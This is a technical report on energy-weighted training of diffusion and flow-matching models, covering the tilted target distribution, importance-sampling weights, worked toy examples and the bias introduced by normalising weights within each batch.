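# Energy-weighted training of diffusion and flow models, and how well it controls their outputs

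## Diffusion models, flow matching and energy functions

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, such as images, molecular structures or robot movements, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. After ordinary training, both kinds of model produce wanted and unwanted samples in roughly the same proportions as their training set. Energy-weighted training shifts those proportions. Each training example is given an energy, a score that is low for wanted samples and high for unwanted ones, and the example's influence on training falls exponentially as its energy rises. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025) worked out the method for both kinds of model in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

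### Noising and denoising

Training a diffusion model begins by spoiling good data. Let x₀ be a clean sample and let time t run from 0, where the data are clean, to 1, where only noise remains. The noised sample at time t is

xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise, αₜ shrinks from 1 towards 0 and σₜ grows from 0 towards 1. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, divided this process into 1,000 small steps. Many small Gaussian steps add up to one large Gaussian step, so the formula jumps to any noise level at once, with no need to simulate the steps before it.

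One round of their training goes as follows. Draw a clean image, a random time and some noise; mix them; have the network predict the noise from the mixture; adjust the network to reduce the squared error. Averaged over all draws, that error is the denoising loss:

𝔼 ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction and 𝔼 means "average". To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this down to t = 0. Ho and colleagues had first derived a loss with a separate factor on each noise level. Dropping those factors improved the images a great deal: on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, lower being better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

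The same network also estimates the score, the gradient ∇ log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the distribution of noised samples at time t. At each point, the score gives the direction in which probability rises fastest. It can't be computed directly for real data, but for a single known clean sample it is −ε/σₜ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents Pascal Vincent's proof that a network trained with squared error to predict these single-sample scores learns the score of the whole noised distribution. Dividing the predicted noise by −σₜ therefore gives an estimate of the score.

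### Why the best answer is an average

Many combinations of clean sample and noise lead to the same noised point, and the network receives only the point and the time. It has to return one answer for all of them. For any answer c, the expected squared error is the squared distance from c to the mean of the possible targets, plus a spread that c cannot affect. So the best answer is the mean. If the network predicts clean samples, it should return the average of the clean samples that could have produced the point, each counted according to how probable it is given that point. Tweedie's formula, which Lai and colleagues also derive, links this average to the score:

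αₜ 𝔼[x₀ | xₜ] = xₜ + σₜ² ∇ log pₜ(xₜ).

Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, −1 and +1, and the noising rule is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. If the network receives the value 0.5 at t = 0.5, either the clean value was +1 and the noise 0, or the clean value was −1 and the noise 2. Noise of 0 is about 7.4 times as likely as noise of 2, so +1 has probability 0.88, and the best prediction is the probability-weighted average of the two clean values, 0.76. This number doesn't occur in the data, but this doesn't cause a problem because the sampler uses the average only as a direction for its next small step, and the average settles on −1 or +1 as the noise falls.

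The probabilities in this average depend on how common each clean sample is in the data, and energy weighting works through this dependence. If +1 were three times as common as −1, the best prediction at every noised point would move toward +1.

### Flow matching

Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, started from paths between noise and data and let the network learn the motion along them. The simplest path is the straight line already used in the toy case, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. A point on this line moves with constant velocity ε − x₀, and whoever runs the training knows that velocity, having drawn both ends. The loss is

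𝔼 ‖v(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²,

where v is the network's output. (Lipman and colleagues put data at t = 1. With data at t = 0, the velocity runs from data to noise and the sampler follows it backwards.)

The target ε − x₀ is a conditional velocity: it belongs to one clean sample. Generation needs the marginal velocity, which moves the entire distribution, and this is once more an average over the clean samples that could lie behind the point:

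uₜ(x) = ∫ uₜ(x | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ = x) dx₀.

Lipman and colleagues proved that following the marginal velocity reproduces the right distribution at every time, whatever the data distribution. They also proved that the loss with conditional targets differs from the loss with marginal targets only by a constant, so both have the same gradients and training doesn't require evaluating the integral. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the network doesn't need information about which pair of data and noise produced the point. In the toy case, the two conditional velocities at 0.5 are −1 and 3, and their weighted average is about −0.52. Following this average backwards in time moves the point up towards +1.

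The generated path can curve even when the conditional paths are straight. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) stresses that the marginal velocity field itself causes the curvature, so even a perfect network would produce a curved path. Samplers take several steps for this reason.

With Gaussian noise, flow matching and diffusion are two ways of writing the same model. On the straight path the best velocity equals (x − 𝔼[x₀ | xₜ = x])/t, so the velocity and the noise can both be computed from the average clean sample. Which of the three a real network outputs still matters. In *Training Flow Matching*, Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026) found on CIFAR-10 that networks that output the velocity denoised best at every noise level and gave the best images, while networks that output the noise failed badly when the noise was strong. They also compared losses that weight some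 noise levels more than others. These weights depend only on t, so they don't change the optimal prediction, whereas a weight that depends on the clean sample x₀ changes the average and therefore the distribution the model generates.

### Energies and where they come from

An energy function E assigns a number to a finished sample, with lower numbers for more desirable samples. A reward is the negative of an energy. The term comes from physics, where a system in contact with a heat bath occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. Energy-based models in machine learning use the same form, setting the probability of x proportional to exp(−E(x)). Lai and colleagues point out that only differences in energy matter, since adding a constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also note that the total probability is fixed, so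 making one region more likely must make the rest less likely.

For molecules and particle systems, E can be the physical energy, computed from the positions of the atoms. In drug and protein design, it is more often the output of a property predictor. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists several such properties, including docking scores (how well a molecule fits a protein), protein stability and how efficiently cells translate an RNA sequence.

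In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses actions to collect reward. The generated sample is an action, and its energy is minus its Q-value. The Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking that action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For image generators, the energy often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to give the preferred one a higher score.

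These sources differ in reliability. Errors in a physical energy come only from approximations in the underlying physics. Property predictors, Q-functions and reward models are usually estimates fitted to limited data, and Uehara and colleagues warn that a model optimised against such an estimate can come to produce samples unlike any in the data, for which the estimate is high but the true reward is low.

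### The tilted distribution

Let p be the distribution of the data, or of a pretrained model. Energy weighting aims at the tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x) exp(−βE(x)) / Z, with Z = 𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE(x))].

The strength β sets how strongly q favours low energy. At β = 0, q equals p. As β grows, q concentrates on the lowest-energy samples that p can produce. Where p is zero, q is also zero, however low the energy. Dividing by Z, the average of exp(−βE) over samples from p, makes the probabilities add up to one.

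Only the product βE enters the formula, so a value of β means little without the scale of the energy. If two samples differ in energy by 1, then β = 10 changes their relative odds by a factor of about 22,000.

The definition also needs Z to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this always holds when the reward has an upper limit, which means the energy has a lower limit. Without such a limit, Z can be infinite. For example, if p is a standard normal distribution and E(x) = −x², Z is infinite for every β ≥ 1/2, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

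Why this formula and not some other preference for low energy? Suppose a designer wants high reward but does not want to stray far from p, because p holds what the model knows about realistic images or stable molecules. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ρ‖p): the average, over samples from ρ, of log(ρ/p), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The designer then looks for the distribution ρ that maximises

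J(ρ) = 𝔼ᵨ[−E(x)] − (1/β) KL(ρ‖p).

Here 1/β is the price of each unit of divergence, so a large β makes departure from p cheap. The solution takes a few lines, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out in full. Put both terms under one average and take out the factor 1/β:

J(ρ) = (1/β) 𝔼ᵨ[log( p(x) exp(−βE(x)) / ρ(x) )].

By the definition of q, the numerator is Z·q(x). Hence

J(ρ) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(ρ‖q).

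The first term does not depend on ρ. The second is never positive and is zero only when ρ = q. The tilted distribution q is therefore the unique optimum, and the maximum is (1/β) log Z.

For example, if +1 in the toy data has energy 0, −1 has energy 1, and β = 1, then Z = (1 + 0.368)/2 = 0.684, and the probability of +1 under q is 0.731.

| Distribution | Probability of +1 | Expected reward | KL from p | J |
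|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, unchanged | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| q, tilted | 0.731 | −0.269 | 0.111 | −0.380 |
| only +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

The value for q is log 0.684, which matches the formula. Banning the unwanted value outright scores worst because, at this penalty weight, the penalty for the added divergence outweighs the extra reward. At any finite β, the tilt makes unwanted samples rarer but does not eliminate them.

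Physicists call q a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy. The same objective is standard for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with p as the prior, exp(−βE) as the evidence and q as the posterior. Several papers on this objective use β or α for the weight on the KL penalty, which is 1/β here.

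The identity specifies the target but not how to reach it. Reinforcement learning maximizes J directly by generating samples from the current model and scoring them. Energy weighting keeps the ordinary regression loss but changes the weight of each example.

### Importance sampling and an older method

Samples from p can stand in for samples from q thanks to a general device of statistics, importance sampling. For any quantity f,

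𝔼_q[f(x)] = 𝔼ₚ[f(x) · q(x)/p(x)].

An average under q equals an average under p with each sample weighted by q/p. The distribution that supplies the samples, here p, is called the proposal, and it must cover every region where q has probability. This condition holds when q is a tilted version of p, and the ratio is then w(x) = exp(−βE(x))/Z. In the toy case, the weights are 1.46 for +1 and 0.54 for −1, which average one. The mean of the data under q is therefore (1.46 − 0.54)/2 = 0.46, computed without sampling from q. A training loss is also an average, so the same weights apply to it.

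Weighting a regression by exponentiated reward long predates diffusion models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robot arms to learn motor commands without an accurate model of their own mechanics. They built on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that treats rewards as if they were probabilities and therefore needs them to be positive. Their method tries out commands, transforms each result r into τ exp(−τr), divides by the sum over all trials, and uses the normalized values as weights in a least-squares fit of commands to situations. In their worked example r is a quadratic cost, so the weights have the form exp(−βE), with τ as β. They also let τ adapt during learning, which made a one-dimensional example converge four times faster. A simulated arm with three joints learned nearly optimal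 commands in about two hours of real-time training. A simulated seven-joint arm took about six hours and followed its path almost as well, with commands somewhat further from the optimum.

Peters and Schaal's policy was a bell curve around a single predicted command. This caused a problem because several different commands can produce the same hand movement, yet their average may be physically invalid. They had to divide the robot's states into small regions in which averaging was safe. Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because the average guides only one denoising step, and the finished sample can still be one of the valid commands.

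Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues later showed, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), that when rewards are positive and the policy can take any form, each round multiplies the probability of an action by its Q-value and divides by the average Q-value in that state. This is the same tilt, with Q in place of exp(−βE) and the average Q-value in place of Z. They proved that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) adds explicit bounds on the number of rounds required.

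Štrupl and colleagues also corrected Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In general, such a transformation can change which policy is best. For example, suppose one action returns 0 or 2 with equal chance and another always returns 1.1. The safe action is better on average, but the exponentiated returns average 4.2 for the gamble and 3.0 for the safe action. Weights computed from single outcomes therefore favour actions that occasionally return a lot. Using minus the Q-value as the energy avoids this when the Q-values are accurate, because the Q-function averages over chance outcomes before the exponential is applied.

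## How weighting the training loss changes what the model generates

Ordinary training draws clean samples from p, so the network learns the averages that belong to p. To generate the tilted distribution q it would have to train on samples from q, which nobody has. Zhang and colleagues get the same result from samples of p by multiplying each sample's loss by its weight, w(x₀) = exp(−βE(x₀))/Z. For flow matching, the loss becomes

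𝔼[ w(x₀) ‖v(xₜ, t) − uₜ(xₜ | x₀)‖² ],

where x₀ comes from p, t is random, xₜ is the noised sample and uₜ(xₜ | x₀) is the conditional velocity (ε − x₀ on the straight path). The diffusion version puts the same weight on the regression for the score:

𝔼[ w(x₀) ‖s(xₜ, t) + ε/σₜ‖² ],

where s is the network's estimate of the score. The energy appears nowhere else. The noising, the network and the regression targets stay as they were, and the sampler runs without ever evaluating E.

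The loss weights affect what the model generates because many clean samples could have produced the same noised point, and the network must make a single prediction for all of them. The weights determine how much each sample counts in that prediction. If the network could fit every target perfectly, its loss would be zero under any weights.

### From the weighted loss to the tilted distribution

Suppose for a moment that samples from q were available. Write ℓ(x₀) for the ordinary loss on one clean sample, averaged over times and noise. Since q(x₀) = p(x₀)w(x₀), the loss under q is

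∫ q(x₀) ℓ(x₀) dx₀ = ∫ p(x₀) w(x₀) ℓ(x₀) dx₀,

and the right-hand side is the weighted loss under p. The two agree for every setting of the network's parameters, so their gradients agree too. This use of importance sampling works equally well for denoising and flow matching, and Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, write it as a single identity for both. Nor do the samples have to come from p. A separate paper with a similar name, *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025), uses an arbitrary proposal, in which case the weight is the target density divided by the proposal's density.

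The weight must depend only on the clean sample. *Weighted Conditional Flow Matching* (2025) examines weights w(ε, x₀) that also depend on the noise, to favour pairs in which the noise and the sample are close together. It shows that using such a weight is equivalent to drawing the pairs from a new joint distribution. This generally changes the distribution of the noise as well as the data, so a sampler that starts from plain Gaussian noise would start from the wrong distribution.

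The next step is to find the network's best answer at one noised point x. Let

w̄ₜ(x) = 𝔼ₚ[w(x₀) | xₜ = x]

be the average weight of the clean samples that may lie behind x. For an answer c, the weighted squared error at x is

w̄ₜ(x) ‖c‖² − 2c · 𝔼ₚ[w(x₀) uₜ(x | x₀) | xₜ = x] + a constant.

Setting the gradient to zero gives

v*(x, t) = 𝔼ₚ[w(x₀) uₜ(x | x₀) | xₜ = x] / w̄ₜ(x).

The best velocity is thus the weighted average of the conditional velocities. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with diffusion policies, does this calculation for general weights and notes that, unlike in the unweighted case, the weights behind a given point don't average to one. The formula therefore has to divide by their average, w̄ₜ(x), which must be positive.

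Bayes' rule shows which distribution this average belongs to. Noising q instead of p gives the density qₜ(x) = pₜ(x) w̄ₜ(x), and the probability that x₀ lies behind x becomes

q(x₀ | xₜ = x) = p(x₀ | xₜ = x) w(x₀) / w̄ₜ(x).

These are the factors in v*, so the weighted average under p is the ordinary average under q, which a network trained on samples from q would learn.

It remains to check that following v* actually produces q. The tool is the continuity equation, which states that the density at a place changes only as probability flows in or out. For a single clean sample it reads

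∂pₜ(x | x₀)/∂t = −∇ · [pₜ(x | x₀) uₜ(x | x₀)].

Multiply both sides by p(x₀)w(x₀) and integrate over x₀. The weight depends on neither x nor t, so it passes through both derivatives, leaving

∂qₜ(x)/∂t = −∇ · [qₜ(x) v*(x, t)].

So v* carries the noised versions of q into one another at every time. At t = 1 the noised point retains no information about x₀, the average weight is 1, and q₁ is the same Gaussian noise as before. A sampler that starts from this noise and follows v* back to t = 0 ends with samples from q. This is Theorem 4.1 of Zhang and colleagues, who write the average weight in terms of an intermediate energy, the energy that applies to a half-noised sample:

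Eₜ(x) = −log 𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE(x₀)) | xₜ = x],

so that w̄ₜ(x) = exp(−Eₜ(x))/Z.

Their Theorem 4.3 then connects v* to the training loss. Up to a constant, the weighted loss equals

𝔼[ w̄ₜ(xₜ) ‖v(xₜ, t) − v*(xₜ, t)‖² ],

with xₜ drawn from pₜ. The practical gain is that nobody has to compute v* or Eₜ. Both involve an average over all the clean samples that may lie behind a noised point, and earlier methods trained an additional network to estimate Eₜ or its gradient. Here the regression does the averaging. And because pₜ times w̄ₜ is qₜ, the formula also shows where the loss counts the network's errors: at the noised points typical of q, which the tilted sampler will pass through.

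The diffusion result (the paper's Corollaries 4.7 and 4.8) follows because, with Gaussian noise, a velocity is a multiple of x plus a multiple of the score, and the multipliers are the same for conditional and marginal velocities. The weighted average does not change the x term, so the best score is the weighted average of −ε/σₜ, which equals ∇ log qₜ(x).

A year earlier, Uehara and colleagues described a closely related method, reward-weighted maximum likelihood, for fine-tuning a pretrained diffusion model. It multiplies each squared error by exp(reward/α), where α is 1/β in the notation used here. Their derivation treats each denoising step as a decision. To collect training data for a given step, the current model runs down to that step and the pretrained model finishes the sample. They observed that the resulting loss closely resembles a reward-weighted version of the ordinary noise-prediction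 loss. Zhang and colleagues' loss, by contrast, needs only finished samples and fresh noise.

### Two data points

The toy data has −1 and +1 in equal numbers, with energy 1 for −1 and energy 0 for +1. If β = ln 9, about 2.2, then exp(−βE) is 1/9 for −1 and 1 for +1, and Z is their average, 5/9. Dividing by Z gives weights of 0.2 and 1.8. Multiplying these by the original probabilities of one half gives target probabilities of 10% for −1 and 90% for +1.

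Now consider a noised value of 0, which is equally compatible with both clean values at every noise level. The best unweighted prediction of the clean value is 0, halfway between them. With weights it is

(0.2 × (−1) + 1.8 × 1) / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.8.

On the straight path at t = 0.5, the conditional velocity at this point is 2 if the clean value was −1 and −2 if it was +1. The plain average of the two is 0, and the weighted average is −1.6. The sampler follows velocities backwards in time, so the weighted average moves the point up towards +1. The results for other noised values at t = 0.5 are as follows.

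| Noised value | Best prediction without weights | Average weight | Best prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.96 | 0.23 | −0.72 |
| −0.5 | −0.76 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.77 | 1.00 |

Weighting changes the prediction most where the noised value leaves the clean value uncertain. At 1, the noised value nearly determines the clean one, so weighting has little effect. More surprisingly, the weighted prediction at −0.5 is slightly positive because +1 is nine times as common in the target, even though a clean −1 lands at −0.5 when its noise is zero.

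Over a full run of the sampler, these shifted predictions produce the right proportions. In one dimension, paths that follow a velocity field cannot cross, so the samples keep the order of their starting noise. Without weights, starting noise below 0 ends at −1 and the rest ends at +1. With weights, only the lowest 10% of the starting noise, below about −1.28, ends at −1.

### What the proof takes for granted

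Zhang and colleagues state that the minimum of their loss is the tilted velocity, given enough network capacity and infinite data. Capacity matters because the derivation optimises the velocity at each noised point separately, which a real network may not be able to do because it shares parameters across all points. Infinite data matters because the averages are over p, and a finite dataset contains only some samples from it. To generate the tilted distribution exactly, the optimiser must also reach the minimum, and the sampler must follow the learned velocity without numerical error.

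*Timestep Weighting* (2026) requires that Z be finite and that the average clean sample behind a noised point exist. The condition that p cover q always holds when q is a tilted distribution, but only because q leaves out whatever p lacks. If the toy data contained only −1, which has energy 1, then Z would equal exp(−β), the single weight would be 1 at every strength, and the model would keep generating −1.

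The energies must also be exact, because training uses the weights as given. An error of δ in one sample's energy multiplies its unnormalised weight by exp(−βδ). If the energy is too low by 0.5, that factor is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 10. This problem arose in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues, 2026), which builds on Zhang and colleagues' loss and computes its energies from the estimated densities of two trained flow models. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues point out that weighted flow matching trains towards the distribution that the weights encode and doesn't correct errors in the weights.

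### Weights on samples and weights on noise levels

The weight on samples is separate from the factor λ(t) that many diffusion losses put on noise levels. That factor doesn't change the best prediction, because it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula for v*.

With a real network, λ(t) matters a good deal. Gagneux and colleagues trained identical networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights on noise levels. The weights given here multiply the squared error of the predicted clean image, with data at t = 0. The best was (1 − t)²/t², the signal-to-noise ratio, and the standard flow-matching weight 1/t² came close behind. Both 1/t and 1/t³ did worse than 1/t². They explain this by the statistical rule that a regression should weight observations in inverse proportion to their variance. Near t = 0 the noised image almost determines the clean one, so the remaining variance is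 tiny and the weight has to be large.

The separation holds because the two factors multiply. A weight that mixed sample and time, for example by favouring low energies more strongly at high noise than at low noise, would produce a different target distribution at each noise level. The continuity equation step would fail because the weight could no longer be moved outside the time derivative.

### The training algorithm

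Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for diffusion models starts from a score network, a noise schedule, a strength β, a batch size B and a choice of λ(t). It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of B clean samples, each with its energy.
2. Give sample i the factor gᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βEⱼ), where the sum runs over the batch.
3. For each sample, draw a time tᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise εᵢ, and mix them into a noised sample.
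4. Add up λ(tᵢ) gᵢ ‖s(xₜᵢ, tᵢ) + εᵢ/σₜᵢ‖² over the batch.
5. Adjust the network by one gradient step on this sum.

For flow matching, the noised sample comes from the chosen path and the squared error compares velocities instead of scores. In both cases, the second line is the only addition to standard training. It is a softmax whose denominator replaces B times the unknown Z. In a batch of four toy samples, two of each kind, with β = ln 9, the factors are 0.05 for each −1 and 0.45 for each +1, which are the exact weights 0.2 and 1.8 divided by four. They are exact because the batch has the same proportions as p, which is rare in real batches.

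The energy depends only on the clean sample, so it needs to be evaluated only once per sample, even if training reuses that sample many times with new noise. The algorithm uses the value of E but not its gradient, so the energy can come from a docking program or a laboratory measurement as well as from a neural network.

When p is a pretrained model rather than a dataset, the samples come from the model. Bobrin and colleagues generate a bank of samples, score them once, compute the weights and freeze them. They then continue training the pretrained model with the weighted loss. Unlike some other fine-tuning methods, this doesn't require differentiating through the sampler's many steps.

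### One network for many strengths

A model trained this way works for only one strength β, so a user who wants a different strength has to train again. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues give a variant in which β is an input to the network. For each batch, the algorithm draws β uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum, computes the factors gᵢ with that value, and feeds β to the network in the same form as the time t. The output that minimizes the loss at each β is the weighted average for that strength, so one network can learn the whole family of tilted distributions, and the user picks β when sampling. On two-dimensional toy data, this variant worked about as well as training a separate model for each strength.

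The variant uses a single β for the entire batch, which avoids a problem that Falkiewicz and colleagues work out. If one softmax covered samples with different values of β, each value would count in proportion to its own Z. Suppose half of a large toy batch had β = 0 and the other half had β = ln 9. The unnormalised weights would average 1 in the first half and 5/9 in the second, so the second half would supply only 36% of the total weight instead of 50%. Adding a constant to every energy, which is normally harmless, would also change the balance. Adding 10 would shrink the unnormalised weights at β = ln 9 by a factor of more than three billion and leave those at β = 0 unchanged.

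With unlimited capacity, the extra factor would do no harm, because it is the same for all samples at a given strength and so cancels, as λ(t) does. A real network would fit the strengths with small factors poorly. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore normalise the weights separately within each group of samples that share a strength and a class label. For toy data, each of their batches held 256 groups of 32 samples. At a fixed batch size, larger groups give a better estimate of each Z but leave fewer strengths and labels per step.

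Their energy is log p(x) − log p(x | y), where y is the class label, so an image has low energy if the label makes it much more probable. They tested strengths between 0 and 7 (in this report's notation) on two-dimensional distributions with known densities, so they could compare the results with the exact answer. The samples closely followed the contours of the target.

### Why raising β lowers the energy

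A control is more useful if turning it up always has an effect in the same direction. In the exact theory β has this property. The mean energy under q is

𝔼_q[E] = 𝔼ₚ[E exp(−βE)] / 𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE)].

Differentiate the quotient with respect to β, assuming the averages involved are finite. The numerator's derivative contributes −𝔼_q[E²], and the denominator's contributes +(𝔼_q[E])². Hence

d𝔼_q[E]/dβ = −(𝔼_q[E²] − 𝔼_q[E]²) = −Var_q(E).

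Variance is never negative, so the mean energy never rises as β grows. It strictly decreases unless all samples from p have the same energy.

The formula also gives the rate at which the mean energy falls as β increases. In the toy case at β = 0, the mean energy is 0.5 and falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of β. At β = ln 9 the mean is 0.1 and the rate is 0.09, and at β = 4.6 the mean is 0.01 and the rate is about 0.01. The fall slows because the unwanted value is already rare, so little variance remains. If the energies under p instead follow a normal distribution with variance s², tilting shifts the distribution without narrowing it, and the mean keeps falling by s² per unit of β however large β gets. So no single value of β counts as strong for every problem, even when the energies are rescaled to a common spread.

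Ma and colleagues prove that any weight that increases with reward, not just the exponential, gives a mean reward at least as high as before, provided the weights average one. The gain equals the covariance between reward and weight under p, which can't be negative when the weight increases with reward. The variance formula follows from the same argument, because a small increase in β reweights q by a factor that increases slightly with reward. The exponential weight is optimal for a KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other weights. A chi-squared penalty gives weights that are linear in reward and clipped at zero, so it can exclude the worst samples entirely, which exponential weights can't do at any finite β.

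The same differentiation works for any other property f of a sample:

d𝔼_q[f]/dβ = −Cov_q(f, E).

Let f be 1 when the energy E exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The covariance of f with E is never negative, so for any threshold, the probability of exceeding it never rises with β. This is stronger than showing that the mean energy falls, because it also rules out extreme failures becoming more frequent.

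Properties other than the energy have no such guarantee. Suppose the energy of an image measures how far its colours are from a target colour, and f measures its sharpness. If sharper images under q tend to have higher energies, raising β makes the images blurrier on average, even with perfect training. The covariance between f and the energy also changes as q changes, so sharpness can improve at low β and then decline at higher β while the average energy keeps falling.

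## The normalising expectation and how it is estimated

The results so far assume that the weights use the true Z, the average of exp(−βE) over p. In practice Z is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues replace it with an average over the current batch. When batches are small, this noticeably changes the distribution the model is trained to learn.

### What the true Z does

Z is the same for every sample and, as Zhang and colleagues prove, for every noise level, so leaving it out multiplies the whole loss by Z. This doesn't change the best network, but it makes every gradient Z times as large. In plain gradient descent, that is the same as multiplying the learning rate by Z. Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models, mostly cancels the factor because it rescales gradients by their recent size.

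Z is still useful. If the energies lie around 50 and β = 1, the unnormalised weights are about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small for most optimisers to work with. Dividing by Z makes their average one. It also cancels any constant added to every energy, because exp(−βE) and Z change by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues use this in their two-dimensional tests, where they shift the energies so that the lowest is zero. If the training loss has another term, such as a penalty on large parameters, leaving out Z changes the balance between the two terms and therefore changes the best network.

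### What a batch softmax trains towards

The batch estimate of Z is

Ẑ = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(−βEⱼ).

Dividing exp(−βEᵢ) by B·Ẑ gives the softmax factor gᵢ in the training algorithm. Although Ẑ is right on average, gᵢ is biased because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

The loss is linear in the weights, so its expected value over all possible batches has a simple form. Write ℓ(x) for the ordinary loss on one clean sample, as before. Every position in the batch contributes equally, which gives

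𝔼[Σᵢ gᵢ ℓ(xᵢ)] = ∫ p(x) w_B(x) ℓ(x) dx, with w_B(x) = B · 𝔼[g₁ | x₁ = x].

The effective weight of a sample, w_B(x), is B times the softmax factor it receives, averaged over all the batches it could appear in. The factors in a batch add up to one, so w_B averages one under p, and q_B(x) = p(x) w_B(x) is a probability distribution. The expected gradient equals that of ordinary training on samples from q_B. A lower learning rate or a longer run averages out the noise between batches, but training still leads to q_B rather than q.

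There is another way to produce a sample from q_B: draw B samples from p and pick one of them with the softmax probabilities. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this procedure as a way of choosing among a language model's answers, and derives the formula

q_B(x) = p(x) exp(−βE(x)) · 𝔼[ B / (exp(−βE(x)) + Σⱼ exp(−βE(xⱼ))) ],

where the sum runs over B − 1 other samples from p. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (2017) had found the same kind of distribution in a different model, and noted that it equals the proposal for a single sample and approaches the true target as the number of samples grows.

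With B = 1, the only factor is 1 whatever the energy, so there is no steering. With larger batches, no factor can exceed 1, so no effective weight can exceed B. If the exact weight of a very good sample is 500, a batch of 64 can give it a weight of at most 64 at any strength. As β goes to infinity, the softmax puts all its weight on the best sample in the batch, and q_B becomes the distribution of the best of B random samples. The exact target instead concentrates on the lowest energy that p can produce.

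### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the data has energy 0, 90% has energy 1, and exp(−β) = 0.01. Then Z = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The exact weights are 9.17 for low-energy data and 0.092 for high-energy data, so low-energy samples make up 91.7% of the exact target.

With B = 2, both samples have low energy in 1% of batches. Another 18% of batches contain one sample of each kind, and the low-energy one gets 1/1.01 = 99% of the weight. In the remaining 81%, both samples have high energy and share all the weight. On average, low-energy samples therefore get 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.99 = 18.8% of the weight. The same calculation gives these shares for other batch sizes.

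| Batch size | Low-energy share at exp(−β) = 0.01 | Low-energy share as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| 8 | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 90.3% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited (exact Z) | 91.7% | 100% |

Most of the error at B = 16 comes from batches with no low-energy sample, which are 18.5% of the total. Softmax factors add up to one in every batch, so these batches count as much as any other. With the true Z, each of the 16 samples in such a batch would have a weight of 0.092, and the batch would count about an eleventh as much as an average one.

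A larger β can't make up for a small batch here. With 16 samples, the low-energy share never exceeds 81.5%, however large β is. Raising β still lowers the mean energy, because the variance formula for the exact target also holds within each batch, but the mean can't fall below the average energy of the best sample in a batch of B. Batch size is in effect a second strength setting, so two models trained with the same β but different batch sizes have different targets.

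### How fast the error shrinks

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also bounds the distance between the two targets. In the notation used here,

KL(q‖q_B) ≤ log(1 + Var(w)/B),

where Var(w) is the variance of the exact weights under p. For large B, the gap falls in proportion to 1/B, and the paper shows that this rate can't be improved in general. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives the same order for the bias of a self-normalised gradient estimate, and for its mean squared error too. The typical error of one gradient is therefore of order 1/√B, much larger than the bias, which makes the bias hard to notice in any single step. Over thousands of steps, however, the noise averages out and the bias doesn't.

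The 1/B rule applies only when batches are large enough to reliably contain good samples. In the worked example, the leading 1/B term alone gives a low-energy share of 87% at B = 16, but the true share is 75%.

The batch size needed can also grow very quickly with strength. If the energies span a range of at most 1, the paper guarantees a divergence below ε as long as β ≤ log(1 + 4Bε). For ε = 0.01, a batch of 256 satisfies this up to β = 2.4, but at β = 10 the guarantee needs a batch of about 550,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller batches may well be enough, particularly when low-energy samples are common. A second bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1. It limits the relative shortfall in mean reward to at most M/(M + B), where M + 1 is the exact weight that a sample with the maximum reward would have. A batch many times larger than that weight is therefore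 enough to keep this shortfall small.

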